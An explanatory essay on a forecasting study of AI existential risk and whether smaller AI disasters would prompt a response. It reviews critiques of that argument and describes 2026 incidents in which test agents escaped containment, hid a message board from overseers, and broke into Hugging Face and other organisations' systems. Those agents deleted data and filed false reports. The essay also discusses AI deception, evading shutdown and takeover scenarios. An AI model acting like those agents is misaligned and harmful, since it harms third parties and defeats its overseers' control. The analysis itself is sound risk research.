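# Will smaller AI disasters prompt action in time? The skeptics' argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's study and the replies to it

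## The study's forecasts of AI disasters, dangerous capabilities and regulation

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organization that studies forecasting, had 22 people debate whether AI might end civilization by 2100. Eleven of them, called the skeptics here, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by then below 1%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The other two were domain experts, or specialists in a relevant field. The skeptics' 11 opponents, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. That term covered human extinction, and also a collapse to under $1 trillion of yearly world output or under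 1 million people that lasted at least a million years.

Many of the skeptics argued that AI would do visible harm on a smaller scale first, and that people would respond before a catastrophe could end civilization. Several of the study's cruxes concern those steps. A crux is a question, usually one that resolves by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the danger by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants how likely each crux event was to happen by 2030 and, if it did, how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be by 2100. The second probability is called the "risk" below. Before assuming any of these events, the median skeptic put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the median member of the concerned group put it at 25%.

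| Crux | Chance by 2030, skeptics | Chance by 2030, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics | Risk if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning shot" (flash) | 3% | 17% | 0.25% | 32% |
| "Escalating warning shots" (flash) | 0.2% | 9% | 0.32% | 37% |
| "Escalating warning shots" (in-depth) | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| "ARC Evals" (in-depth) | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Required testing before deployment (flash) | 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 21% |
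| At least 4 of 12 policy ideas (flash) | 15% | 65% | 0.1% | 20% |
| At least 5 of 12 policy ideas (in-depth) | 50% | 36% | 0.1% | 18% |

All figures are group medians. Participants spent about ten minutes on a flash forecast and about an hour on an in-depth one.

### Disasters by 2030

The "Warning shot" crux would come true if an AI system caused more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. "Escalating warning shots" would come true if a disaster killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, and a second disaster within three years was ten times larger on either measure.

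The organizers wanted to count cases of AI acting on its own, or of harm that would have been impossible without major advances in AI. A terrorist who used AI to build a far more dangerous bioweapon would count, but drones in the war in Ukraine would not, because similar violence could have happened without them. Economic damage other than a fall in a company's market value would also count, so a disaster that killed nobody could qualify.

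The skeptics argue that if AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten civilization, smaller harms will come first and people will respond to them. This is consistent with their forecast of few such early warnings, because many of them thought that truly dangerous AI was a long way off. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group.

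The two disaster cruxes also give a rough measure of how much each group trusted the response to a disaster. Almost any pair of disasters that satisfied "Escalating warning shots" would also satisfy "Warning shot", because the second disaster alone would be big enough. Dividing the probability of "Escalating warning shots" by that of "Warning shot" therefore estimates the chance that one large disaster turns into an escalating pair. On the flash medians, that chance is about one in 15 for the skeptics and about one in two for the concerned group. The gap could arise because the skeptics expected people to clamp down after the first disaster, but they might instead have thought that AI would be too weak to do anything larger by 2030, or that too little time would be left for a second disaster.

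Two escalating disasters would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the skeptics would have been wrong twice, first about how dangerous AI was and then about how well people would control it. Blake, a skeptic (all participants' names are aliases), wrote that a limited warning shot "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm", while physical harms that continued or escalated would raise the estimate, although not radically. A single disaster is therefore compatible with the skeptics' argument and may even support it, but a second, larger one would mean that the response to the first had failed.

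Even then, the median skeptic would be almost 99% confident that no existential catastrophe would follow by 2100. If two disasters on that scale would show that the response had failed, most of that confidence must come from something other than trust in the response. The skeptics' written arguments suggest that it comes from their views that killing everyone is very hard and that 2100 is soon.

The concerned group's answers are harder to interpret because they moved in opposite directions. Supposing that two escalating disasters had occurred raised the group's median risk to 37% in the flash forecast but lowered it to 17% in the in-depth forecast. In a footnote, Rosenberg and colleagues compare that 17% with an initial forecast of 28.4%, which was the group's mean. The initial median was 25%, so the drop is eight percentage points rather than 11.

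Either way, the direction reversed, and the in-depth result is based on answers from only seven of the 11 members of the concerned group. Three would raise their estimates and four would lower them, and individual answers ran from 6% to 90%. The median of seven answers is one person's number, so a single change of mind could have moved it a long way. The study's report gives the swing as a reason to doubt how robust any of these forecasts are.

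With that warning in place, some arithmetic is still useful. Multiplying the chance of the two disasters by the risk that would follow gives the part of a group's total risk that lies in worlds where both disasters happen by 2030:

- For the skeptics, 0.25% × 1.3% is about 0.003 percentage points, out of a total risk of 0.1%.
- For the concerned group, 5% × 17% is 0.85 percentage points, out of a total risk of 25%.

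The two groups' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 250, but both seem to place about 97% of it in worlds without two such disasters by 2030, which leaves about 3% for worlds that have them.

The match is probably partly a coincidence. The calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people, so the result need not reflect anyone's actual view. The flash medians give quite different shares, about 0.6% for the skeptics and 13% for the concerned group. Readers can repeat the calculation for each participant, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains everyone's conditional forecasts under aliases.

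The 97% includes worlds that get some warning, such as those with one disaster, with harms below the thresholds, or with disasters in the 2030s or later. The concerned group's median date of 2045 leaves 15 years after the 2030 deadline for something to go visibly wrong. The arithmetic suggests that an uneventful period up to 2030 should not reassure either group very much, because without the two disasters the concerned group's median would be about 23% and the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%.

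### A warning without a disaster

People might also learn of the danger before anyone gets hurt. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether leading AI models could pose catastrophic risks. The crux named after it would come true if METR or a similar group concluded by the end of 2030 that such models could make workable plans to copy themselves, could acquire resources, and could evade attempts to shut them down "in the wild". The models would have to show these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulated them.

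The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median member of the concerned group gave it 25%. Forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 25% among the skeptics and from 3% to 60% among the concerned.

This crux would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, more than any other crux resolving by 2030. Much of that would come from evaluators finding nothing, in which case the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%.

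A positive finding would make nine of the 11 skeptics more worried and leave the other two unmoved. Gus's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.5% to 5%. Kim's would rise from 0.02% to 5% because of the fear that a self-copying AI was secretly pursuing its own goal, though Kim still thought extinction unlikely. The median skeptic's estimate after such a finding is 1% in the report's main results but 0.25% in an appendix. On either figure, the skeptics were more worried by what the finding would reveal about AI than reassured by any hope that it would prompt people to act.

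James, another skeptic, put more weight on the reaction. The capabilities might be present only in a weak form, James argued, and nothing in the question required them to appear outside a test or to lead to harm. Besides, a positive result "likely would lead humans to ramp up alignment and guardrail efforts". ("Alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.)

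The concerned group split over the same point:

- Zoe would be slightly less worried, because a finding by 2030 would mean that people were running these evaluations well.
- Riley thought that the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that there was less time, and did not know how the two would balance out. Riley's own numbers still went up, from 30% to 35%.
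- Yael, who admitted to being confused, leaned toward reading it as a bad sign and went from 22.9% to 30.5%.
- Xander added ten percentage points to a baseline of 35%, on the ground that powerful AI would be closer than expected.

Riley and James, from opposite camps, made much the same prediction about how people would react, but they disagreed about what the capabilities would mean. James doubted that they would matter much, whereas Riley thought they would mean that the dangerous period was arriving early. This difference explains the dispute better than the idea that only one side believes in warnings.

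Ume, in the concerned group, would make the largest change, dropping from 60% to 3%, for a reason that had little to do with the response. Ume reasoned that a misaligned AI clever enough to pass such a test would probably also be clever enough to hide the fact, so a model that openly displayed these abilities would most likely share its developers' aims.

Some skeptics doubted that they would treat a positive finding as a warning. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance, far above the skeptics' median, but if it came true, Blake's forecast would rise only from about 0.20% to 0.22%. Blake thought evaluators learn less from pressing a model into behaving badly in a test than from seeing it do so unprompted. Eve suspected that safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically met the criteria. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would be much harder to dispute on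 such grounds.

### Regulation

The skeptics' forecasts about regulation are in tension with their argument that people will respond in time, since regulation is an obvious way to respond. They gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the concerned group gave 80%. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk was 0.1% with or without the requirement. Of the ten skeptics who answered, seven would not change their estimates and three would lower them. The concerned group's median did not change either.

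Two more cruxes used a list of 12 ideas for US AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser published in April 2023 through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. In the flash version, at least four of the 12 had to be under way by 2030. Skeptics gave that a 15% chance and the concerned group 65%. In the in-depth version, the federal government had to have formally implemented at least five. Skeptics thought this was more likely than the concerned group did, giving it 50% compared with 36%.

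The concerned group's fall makes sense, since five policies are harder to pass than four. But the skeptics' rise is inconsistent if read as a single view, because a government that has implemented five policies has also implemented four. Some forecasters may have changed their minds after an hour's thought or because of the news. The study ran in April and May 2023, as regulators and the public were beginning to react to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released in March, and Kim reported raising the odds of government regulation since its release. Whatever the cause, we can't tell from these numbers which group expected more regulation.

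The skeptics' low forecast for mandatory testing by 2030 is consistent with their view that governments would act after visible harm, because they gave a large AI disaster by that date only a 3% chance. They also had responses other than regulation in mind. James imagined AI systems that hunt for misaligned AI systems, and others expected developers to build in safeguards voluntarily. In a separate survey on outcomes by 2100, the median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed, whether because of coordinated human decisions, cost or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%.

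That reply explains why the skeptics expected little regulation soon, but not why regulation would change their risk estimates so little. The median skeptic's estimate would be 0.10% with five of Muehlhauser's policy ideas in force and 0.14% without them. An enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months would lower it to 0.09%, though six months is a short part of the 77 years in question. By contrast, all 11 members of the concerned group would lower their estimates if the five policies passed. Their median would be 18% with the policies and about 28% without them.

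The people who doubted that society would respond adequately also gave estimates that depended more on whether it did. The median skeptic seems to rely mainly on slow progress and the difficulty of killing everyone, with society's response as a backup. If so, refuting the skeptics' view that society will respond would raise their low estimate less than refuting their view of how long dangerous AI will take.

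### What the conditional forecasts leave out

That conclusion has to be tentative, because a conditional forecast reflects both the effect of an event and what the event reveals about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues use regulation as their example. A new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to make legislators act. A forecaster could therefore become more worried on hearing of the law without thinking the law harmful. The participants' written reasons suggest that most of them considered both, and did not try to isolate the effect of the event.

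The same problem affects the disaster cruxes. An AI disaster might frighten governments into action, which would lower the estimated risk, but it would also show that AI can cause disasters, which would raise the estimate. The forecast gives only the net effect. The median skeptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.25% after one large disaster. That could be because the government response would do nothing to reduce the risk, or because it would reduce the risk greatly but not enough to offset the new evidence of danger.

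A better test of the skeptics' argument would hold the danger fixed. Forecasters would assume that by 2050 some AI system is capable of ending civilization, then estimate how much lower the risk is if a smaller disaster happened ten years earlier than if none did. None of the study's 37 cruxes had that form.

Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects AI to be harmless will tend to imagine a trivial event that technically meets the question's criteria, while someone who expects the worst will imagine a frightening one. Two such people could give very different answers even if they would react identically to the same actual event.

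There is also some evidence that people misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their estimates very little. Yet of the six who lowered their estimates during the eight-week study, three cited the growing policy response to AI, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%. This slightly supports the skeptics' argument, because the first signs of public and official concern reassured some of the people most worried about AI even though no disaster had occurred.

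### How the forecasters did on AI progress

Most of the cruxes will not resolve until 2030, but some of the earlier forecasts can already be scored. The skeptics had all taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

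AI progressed faster than either group expected, and superforecasters underestimated it more than domain experts did. In its own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, the institute checked both groups' forecasts on four measures of AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

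Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so a general habit of expecting slow change would not explain the error. For instance, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The miss on AI matters because the skeptics' argument assumes that governments will have time to act between the first visible harm and a possible catastrophe. If AI improves faster than the skeptics expect, that interval may be shorter. But the four measures tracked what AI could do, so they did not test anyone's judgment about whether AI would cause disasters or how people would respond to them. The scores also describe the tournament's superforecasters as a group, not the nine who joined the later study, and they do not cover the concerned group, whom the organizers recruited separately.

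Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks up to 2100. These early scores therefore give little reason to prefer a forecast of 0.1% to one of 25%, or the reverse.

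## Objections: no warning, a misread warning, or no action

The skeptics' argument depends on AI doing visible harm before it can do fatal harm, people understanding what the harm means, and governments or developers responding well enough and soon enough. Critics have disputed each step. A failure at the first is final, whereas people who misread or ignore one warning may get another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of AI giving any usable warning, and a 50% chance that people understand and act on each one. The chance of a successful response is then 40% with one warning, 60% with two and 70% with three, but it can't exceed 80% however many warnings there are. The later objections are as serious as the first only if the failures are linked, so that people who ignored the first warning are likely to ignore the next.

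### No usable warning

Several concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, including Teshi and Xander, expected AI to move quickly from human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in all relevant domains. Xander argued that human-level AI could do AI research for far less than it costs to hire people. Citing an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, Xander wrote that the money spent on training GPT-4, perhaps $40 million, would pay to run millions of copies of it. Better AI would then do better research and produce still better AI, so the period in which AI could do serious harm but could not yet defeat humanity might be very short.

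Two skeptics doubted that AI would speed up its own progress explosively. Kim pointed out that many technologies speed up their own progress without the progress running away, as trucks did by carrying truck parts. Kim also thought that if a shortage of researchers were holding AI back, Google would have spent money hiring more of them. Xander replied that there was no large pool of skilled researchers waiting to be hired, and that cheap AI researchers would remove that limit. Dean, writing in 2023, doubted that the industry could make even five times as many chips as it did then, and noted that data centers take years to build. If Dean was right, construction would slow the progress of even a very clever AI and leave more time for things to go visibly wrong.

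But slow progress would not guarantee a warning. Pascal, a concerned participant, expected two to 20 years to pass between AI raising world economic growth to 15% a year and AI becoming capable of causing an existential catastrophe. People would see enormous changes in that time, but many of the changes would look like prosperity. Pascal thought AI might even win public support for developments that left fewer people living beyond its reach.

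Pascal also argued that an AI able to kill 60% of humanity would be clever enough to wait until it was certain of killing everyone. If so, a capable AI would avoid the partial disaster that the skeptics are counting on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, make a similar case in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would not act so clumsily that people could stop it at the last moment, so any disaster humanity survives will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. They also argue that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI could improve smoothly for years without doing anything unmistakably alarming while it was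 still weak enough to be safe.

The best reply is that weaker systems will lack the skill to wait for the right moment. Kim observed that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people, while a less powerful one would have more reason to try and a worse chance of succeeding. The first attempts would therefore tend to fail. Dean added that AI short of superintelligence could not deceive people well and would get caught.

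The record so far partly supports this reply. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list AI models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, lied, and tried to overwrite a successor. These models were more capable of deception than Dean's remark suggests, but people did catch them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe" to the question in their title, so they don't rule out warnings, but they doubt whether anything clear enough to move governments will happen before it is too late.

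Stella, another concerned participant, offered a different reply when the organizers asked for the skeptics' best arguments. Stella wrote that most stories about AI killing everyone assume one system much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is continuous, a superintelligence would have rivals nearly as capable, and those with a stake in the existing order might stop it from, say, hacking into military computers. This would help humanity survive even if nobody got a warning, so it supports the skeptics' low estimates more than it supports their argument about warnings. But Stella added that if developers make an AI safe by limiting what it can do, it may be too limited to stop an AI without those limits.

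If no usable warning comes, the skeptics' argument that people will respond to one fails. They would then have to rely on their other reasons for confidence, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

### A misread warning

The study shows that a predicted warning can do little to change estimates of the risk. One of its ten-minute questions asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals". These are aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any other aim, and they are central to many arguments for AI risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 21% whether or not such examples appeared. The skeptics' median was 0.15% if they did and 0.10% if they did not.

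Ume, from the concerned group, thought the behavior was too easy to demonstrate to mean much. Wesley, from the same group, complained that everything depended on who was judging, which made even a quick forecast "essentially meaningless". Gus, a skeptic, expected people to conclude only that they should not trust AI to act on its own.

An argument between Eve, a skeptic, and Wesley suggests that even a fatal accident might not do much to settle the debate about AI risk. Eve quoted Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex, on a well-known thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make paper clips. Plakhov argued that engineers would give a real system a limited goal, such as making plenty of clips within a set time and budget. If the goal were badly chosen, he said, the system might still steal, evade taxes and ignore safety rules, and people in the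 factory might die, but it would have no reason to end the world. Wesley answered that the same kind of reasoning in a sufficiently powerful system would leave humans with very little control.

If an AI did kill factory workers in this way, Wesley could see the deaths as an early version of the catastrophe, while Eve could see them as the kind of limited failure that Plakhov described. A thorough investigation of the accident would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what a stronger system would do.

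Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a much larger disaster, in which a terrorist uses AI to create a bioweapon that kills a substantial part of the population. AI companies respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might add that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

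Both responses would be persuasive because they are partly right. The attack would be a case of misuse, and a model that recognizes a trick is harder to misuse. But both responses would bring more capable AI sooner, and neither would deal with an AI that had dangerous aims of its own. The attack would count under the study's "Warning shot" question, so an event could meet the forecasters' definition and still speed up the race that worries the concerned group.

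Governments might make better choices after such an attack, such as requiring safety tests, limiting access to the strongest models or making those models harder to steal. These measures would also offer some protection against misaligned AI, even if nobody in government had that danger in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that their scenario may be too cynical. They mention that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some American officials had already wanted to overthrow. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might similarly use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI to get the ban passed.

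People may also be slow to learn that AI was responsible. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development imagine an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills thousands of patients. The first reports would come from separate hospitals, which might blame a power failure or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

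The term "warning shot" obscures some of these difficulties. If it means an event that makes people much more concerned, then warning shots raise concern by definition, and nobody can identify one until people have reacted. To make a prediction, the skeptics have to describe a kind of event in advance and say that it will usually change minds. The study avoids the circularity by setting thresholds of deaths and damage, but these do not show whether anyone would learn the right lesson. Critics of the idea also argue that a near miss does no serious harm, so anyone inclined to dismiss the danger can call it a bug that the developers have fixed.

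Participants in online debates about AI safety have tried to work out what kind of event would serve as a warning. One proposed standard is that more than half of policymakers would want to stop AI development afterwards. An AI that took control of a data center might meet that standard, but it might also be able to copy itself elsewhere, and the warning would then come too late. A model that occasionally writes insecure code leaves plenty of time to respond but is easy to ignore. The most useful warning might come from developers catching a model as it breaks through security to copy itself out of their computers. That would be hard to explain away, and the developers might still be able to stop the model.

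One remedy is for people to say beforehand what would change their minds. This was part of the study's purpose, and most of the skeptics said they would worry more if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. But such commitments can be weak. A moderator asked Blake, a skeptic, about an AI that tried to do all of those things instead of the harmless task it was given, such as booking a table for dinner. Blake called this only a "somewhat useful" test, partly because Blake already found some risk of that kind plausible.

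Misreading a single warning would weaken the skeptics' argument but not defeat it, because a later warning might be clearer. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, predict that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it will not be news, because people will have heard similar stories before. If they are right, people who miss one warning are more likely to miss the next, and a long series of small warnings could leave them less prepared than a single large one.

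### No action

The concerned participants also doubted that people who understood the danger would act on it. Riley argued that a company may believe its AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of making the company rich. The company would keep the profits while everyone shared the loss, so it would be inclined to go ahead. Each company's risk might look tolerable, but if ten companies each took an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%.

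Riley assumed that nobody would coordinate the companies, but a frightening event might persuade governments to do it. Zoe argued that governments could still fail, because each wants the strategic advantage, and the more valuable they expect AI to be, the harder it becomes for them to agree on limits. A warning could make this worse by showing how powerful AI is as well as how dangerous. Vincent expected the same pressures to push companies to let AI act with less supervision, and he feared that models would spread quickly to less responsible developers.

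Riley also thought that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. A delay of a few years would matter little if dangerous AI took a century to develop, but it could use up all the time available if Xander was right about the speed of progress.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main historical example. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not take a side. They argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, especially since few researchers do them. Yet in August 2025 the work continued with few restrictions worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

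Governments responded to COVID-19 on a huge scale, but most of that effort, such as closing businesses and buying vaccines, went into fighting a disease that was already killing people. The skeptics' argument requires governments to see one disaster and prevent a worse one of a different kind, which is harder. Still, the comparison is imperfect, because the dispute over the origin of the virus gave opponents of a ban an easy reply. An AI disaster with an obvious cause might produce a stronger response.

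The Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, was a warning that led to effective action. Engineers identified probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. NASA later attempted seven Moon landings, and six succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA could learn from the fire because it understood its spacecraft and had almost got the design right. They say AI companies respond to bad behavior by retraining a model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

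On this view, governments and companies could respond energetically and still fail. Stella agreed, noting that many competent people had worked on the technical problems of AI safety with very limited progress. Blake, though a skeptic, nearly agreed on a call with Wesley. Blake said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, and guessed that the safeguards would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley could not see how this fitted with a risk of only one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a vast number of outcomes that nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this was perhaps a fair description. Wesley wanted to know why humans would be fine in nearly all of them.

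The skeptics' answer to the Apollo comparison is that stopping a technology requires less understanding than repairing it. A government that cannot tell why an AI misbehaved can still forbid companies to build a stronger one. One of the study's moderators noted that regulators had slowed the progress of self-driving cars, and expected governments to restrict AI similarly if there were warning shots. But self-driving cars are much less valuable than the AI Zoe had in mind, and a country can restrict them without worrying that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

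Officials and the public can also begin to respond before any disaster. They did so in 2023, when three concerned participants lowered their forecasts for policy-related reasons. One halved their estimate, citing a shift in public awareness and a public statement by leading figures in AI. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which had barely figured in the original estimate. This participant thought it somewhat likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt useful rules.

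But all three were reacting to attention and the prospect of regulation, before there were any results to judge. Eight of the 11 members of the concerned group did not lower their forecasts on these grounds. However, Rosenberg and colleagues report that no concerned participant named policy as the main disagreement with the skeptics. Many in the group may have worried less about whether governments would act than about whether anyone would know how to make AI safe.

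Campaigners disagree about how much a disaster would add. Some argue that it would help only if the public already understood the danger and a political movement had proposals ready, so the necessary work is the same whether or not a disaster comes. Others, writing in 2026, think that concern could grow enough without one, for example if job losses turned voters against AI. Politicians can often wait for a disaster before regulating an ordinary hazard without much risk to themselves, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. If they came to believe this could happen, they might take AI as seriously as the threat of war.

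Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons well and still responded only partially. After the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms, and each built thousands of warheads. Riley regarded the Cuban missile crisis as one of several occasions when the world came very close to nuclear war, and thought that efforts to stop the weapons from spreading had only partly worked. Complete inaction on AI would defeat the skeptics' argument, but a partial response might be enough if AI develops as slowly as they expect. A partial response would be much less likely to be enough if, as many of the concerned group believed, a single system could escape human control for good.

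## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can take actions on computers as well as write text. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Nobody died, and the damage was far below the thresholds in the study's disaster questions, but the response could show whether people react to small AI failures as the skeptics expected.

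### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the breach to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It also meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. From May onward, some agents got around both restrictions, leaving one another messages on a shared internal service and, in some cases, reaching the internet.

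An OpenAI team noticed this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or realize how much the agents were cooperating. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had made a new one.

Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for help with their test problems, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

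The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's security system raised an alarm. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

More disclosures followed:

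- **Anthropic:** On July 30 Anthropic said that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. It later found a fourth. One model confused a real company with the fictional target of an exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
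- **Meta and Google:** Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. On September 18 Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, notes that Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.
- **Australia:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on September 24 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for Medicare statistics in June. The portal held aggregate data, and the government said that the agent had not seen any personal information.
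- **Anthropic again:** In October the company said that a model meant to practice on a copy of a government form had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The failures at the four companies are less independent than they seem, because Anthropic's four incidents and those at Meta and Google all happened in tests by one contractor, Irregular. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence that models can defeat attempts to contain them, because its agents got around working restrictions.

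### The companies' response

On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause in development over safety. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

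OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach as a reason for the pause, along with early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Astra had no part in the breach. As Fortune explains, the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so OpenAI might well have paused without the breach. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

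On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold and described the protections it would need for release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

The second pause began on September 20, after a research model again gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and that someone began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI still needed about two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch had failed.

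This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. When the work resumed, training was cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new arrangements, which include a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

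Anthropic did not pause in August. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it added monitoring, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and set requirements for outside contractors.

All of these steps were voluntary, and the companies could reverse them. Many people in the industry wanted firmer measures, but these are still only proposals. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law letting the government block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days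 before a much stronger model helped build its successor. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules.

### The governments' response

Governments also moved quickly, although little of what they did created new obligations:

| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to make large developers able to throttle their AI systems | July 23 | Proposed |
| Subpoenas to OpenAI from the attorneys general of Alabama and California | August 20 and September 30 | Binding |
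| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed | Late September | Voluntary |
| White House task force's demand that developers disclose incidents immediately | October | No clear federal law behind it |
| Guidance from three federal agencies on preparing for and handling incidents | October | Voluntary |
| European Union investigation into the Hugging Face breach | October | Under a binding law that may not cover the breach |

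In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such break-ins. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three states define these incidents narrowly, and no break-in so far has clearly met the definition.

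The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, and the EU's AI Office judged the report inadequate. It is still unclear whether the law required a report.

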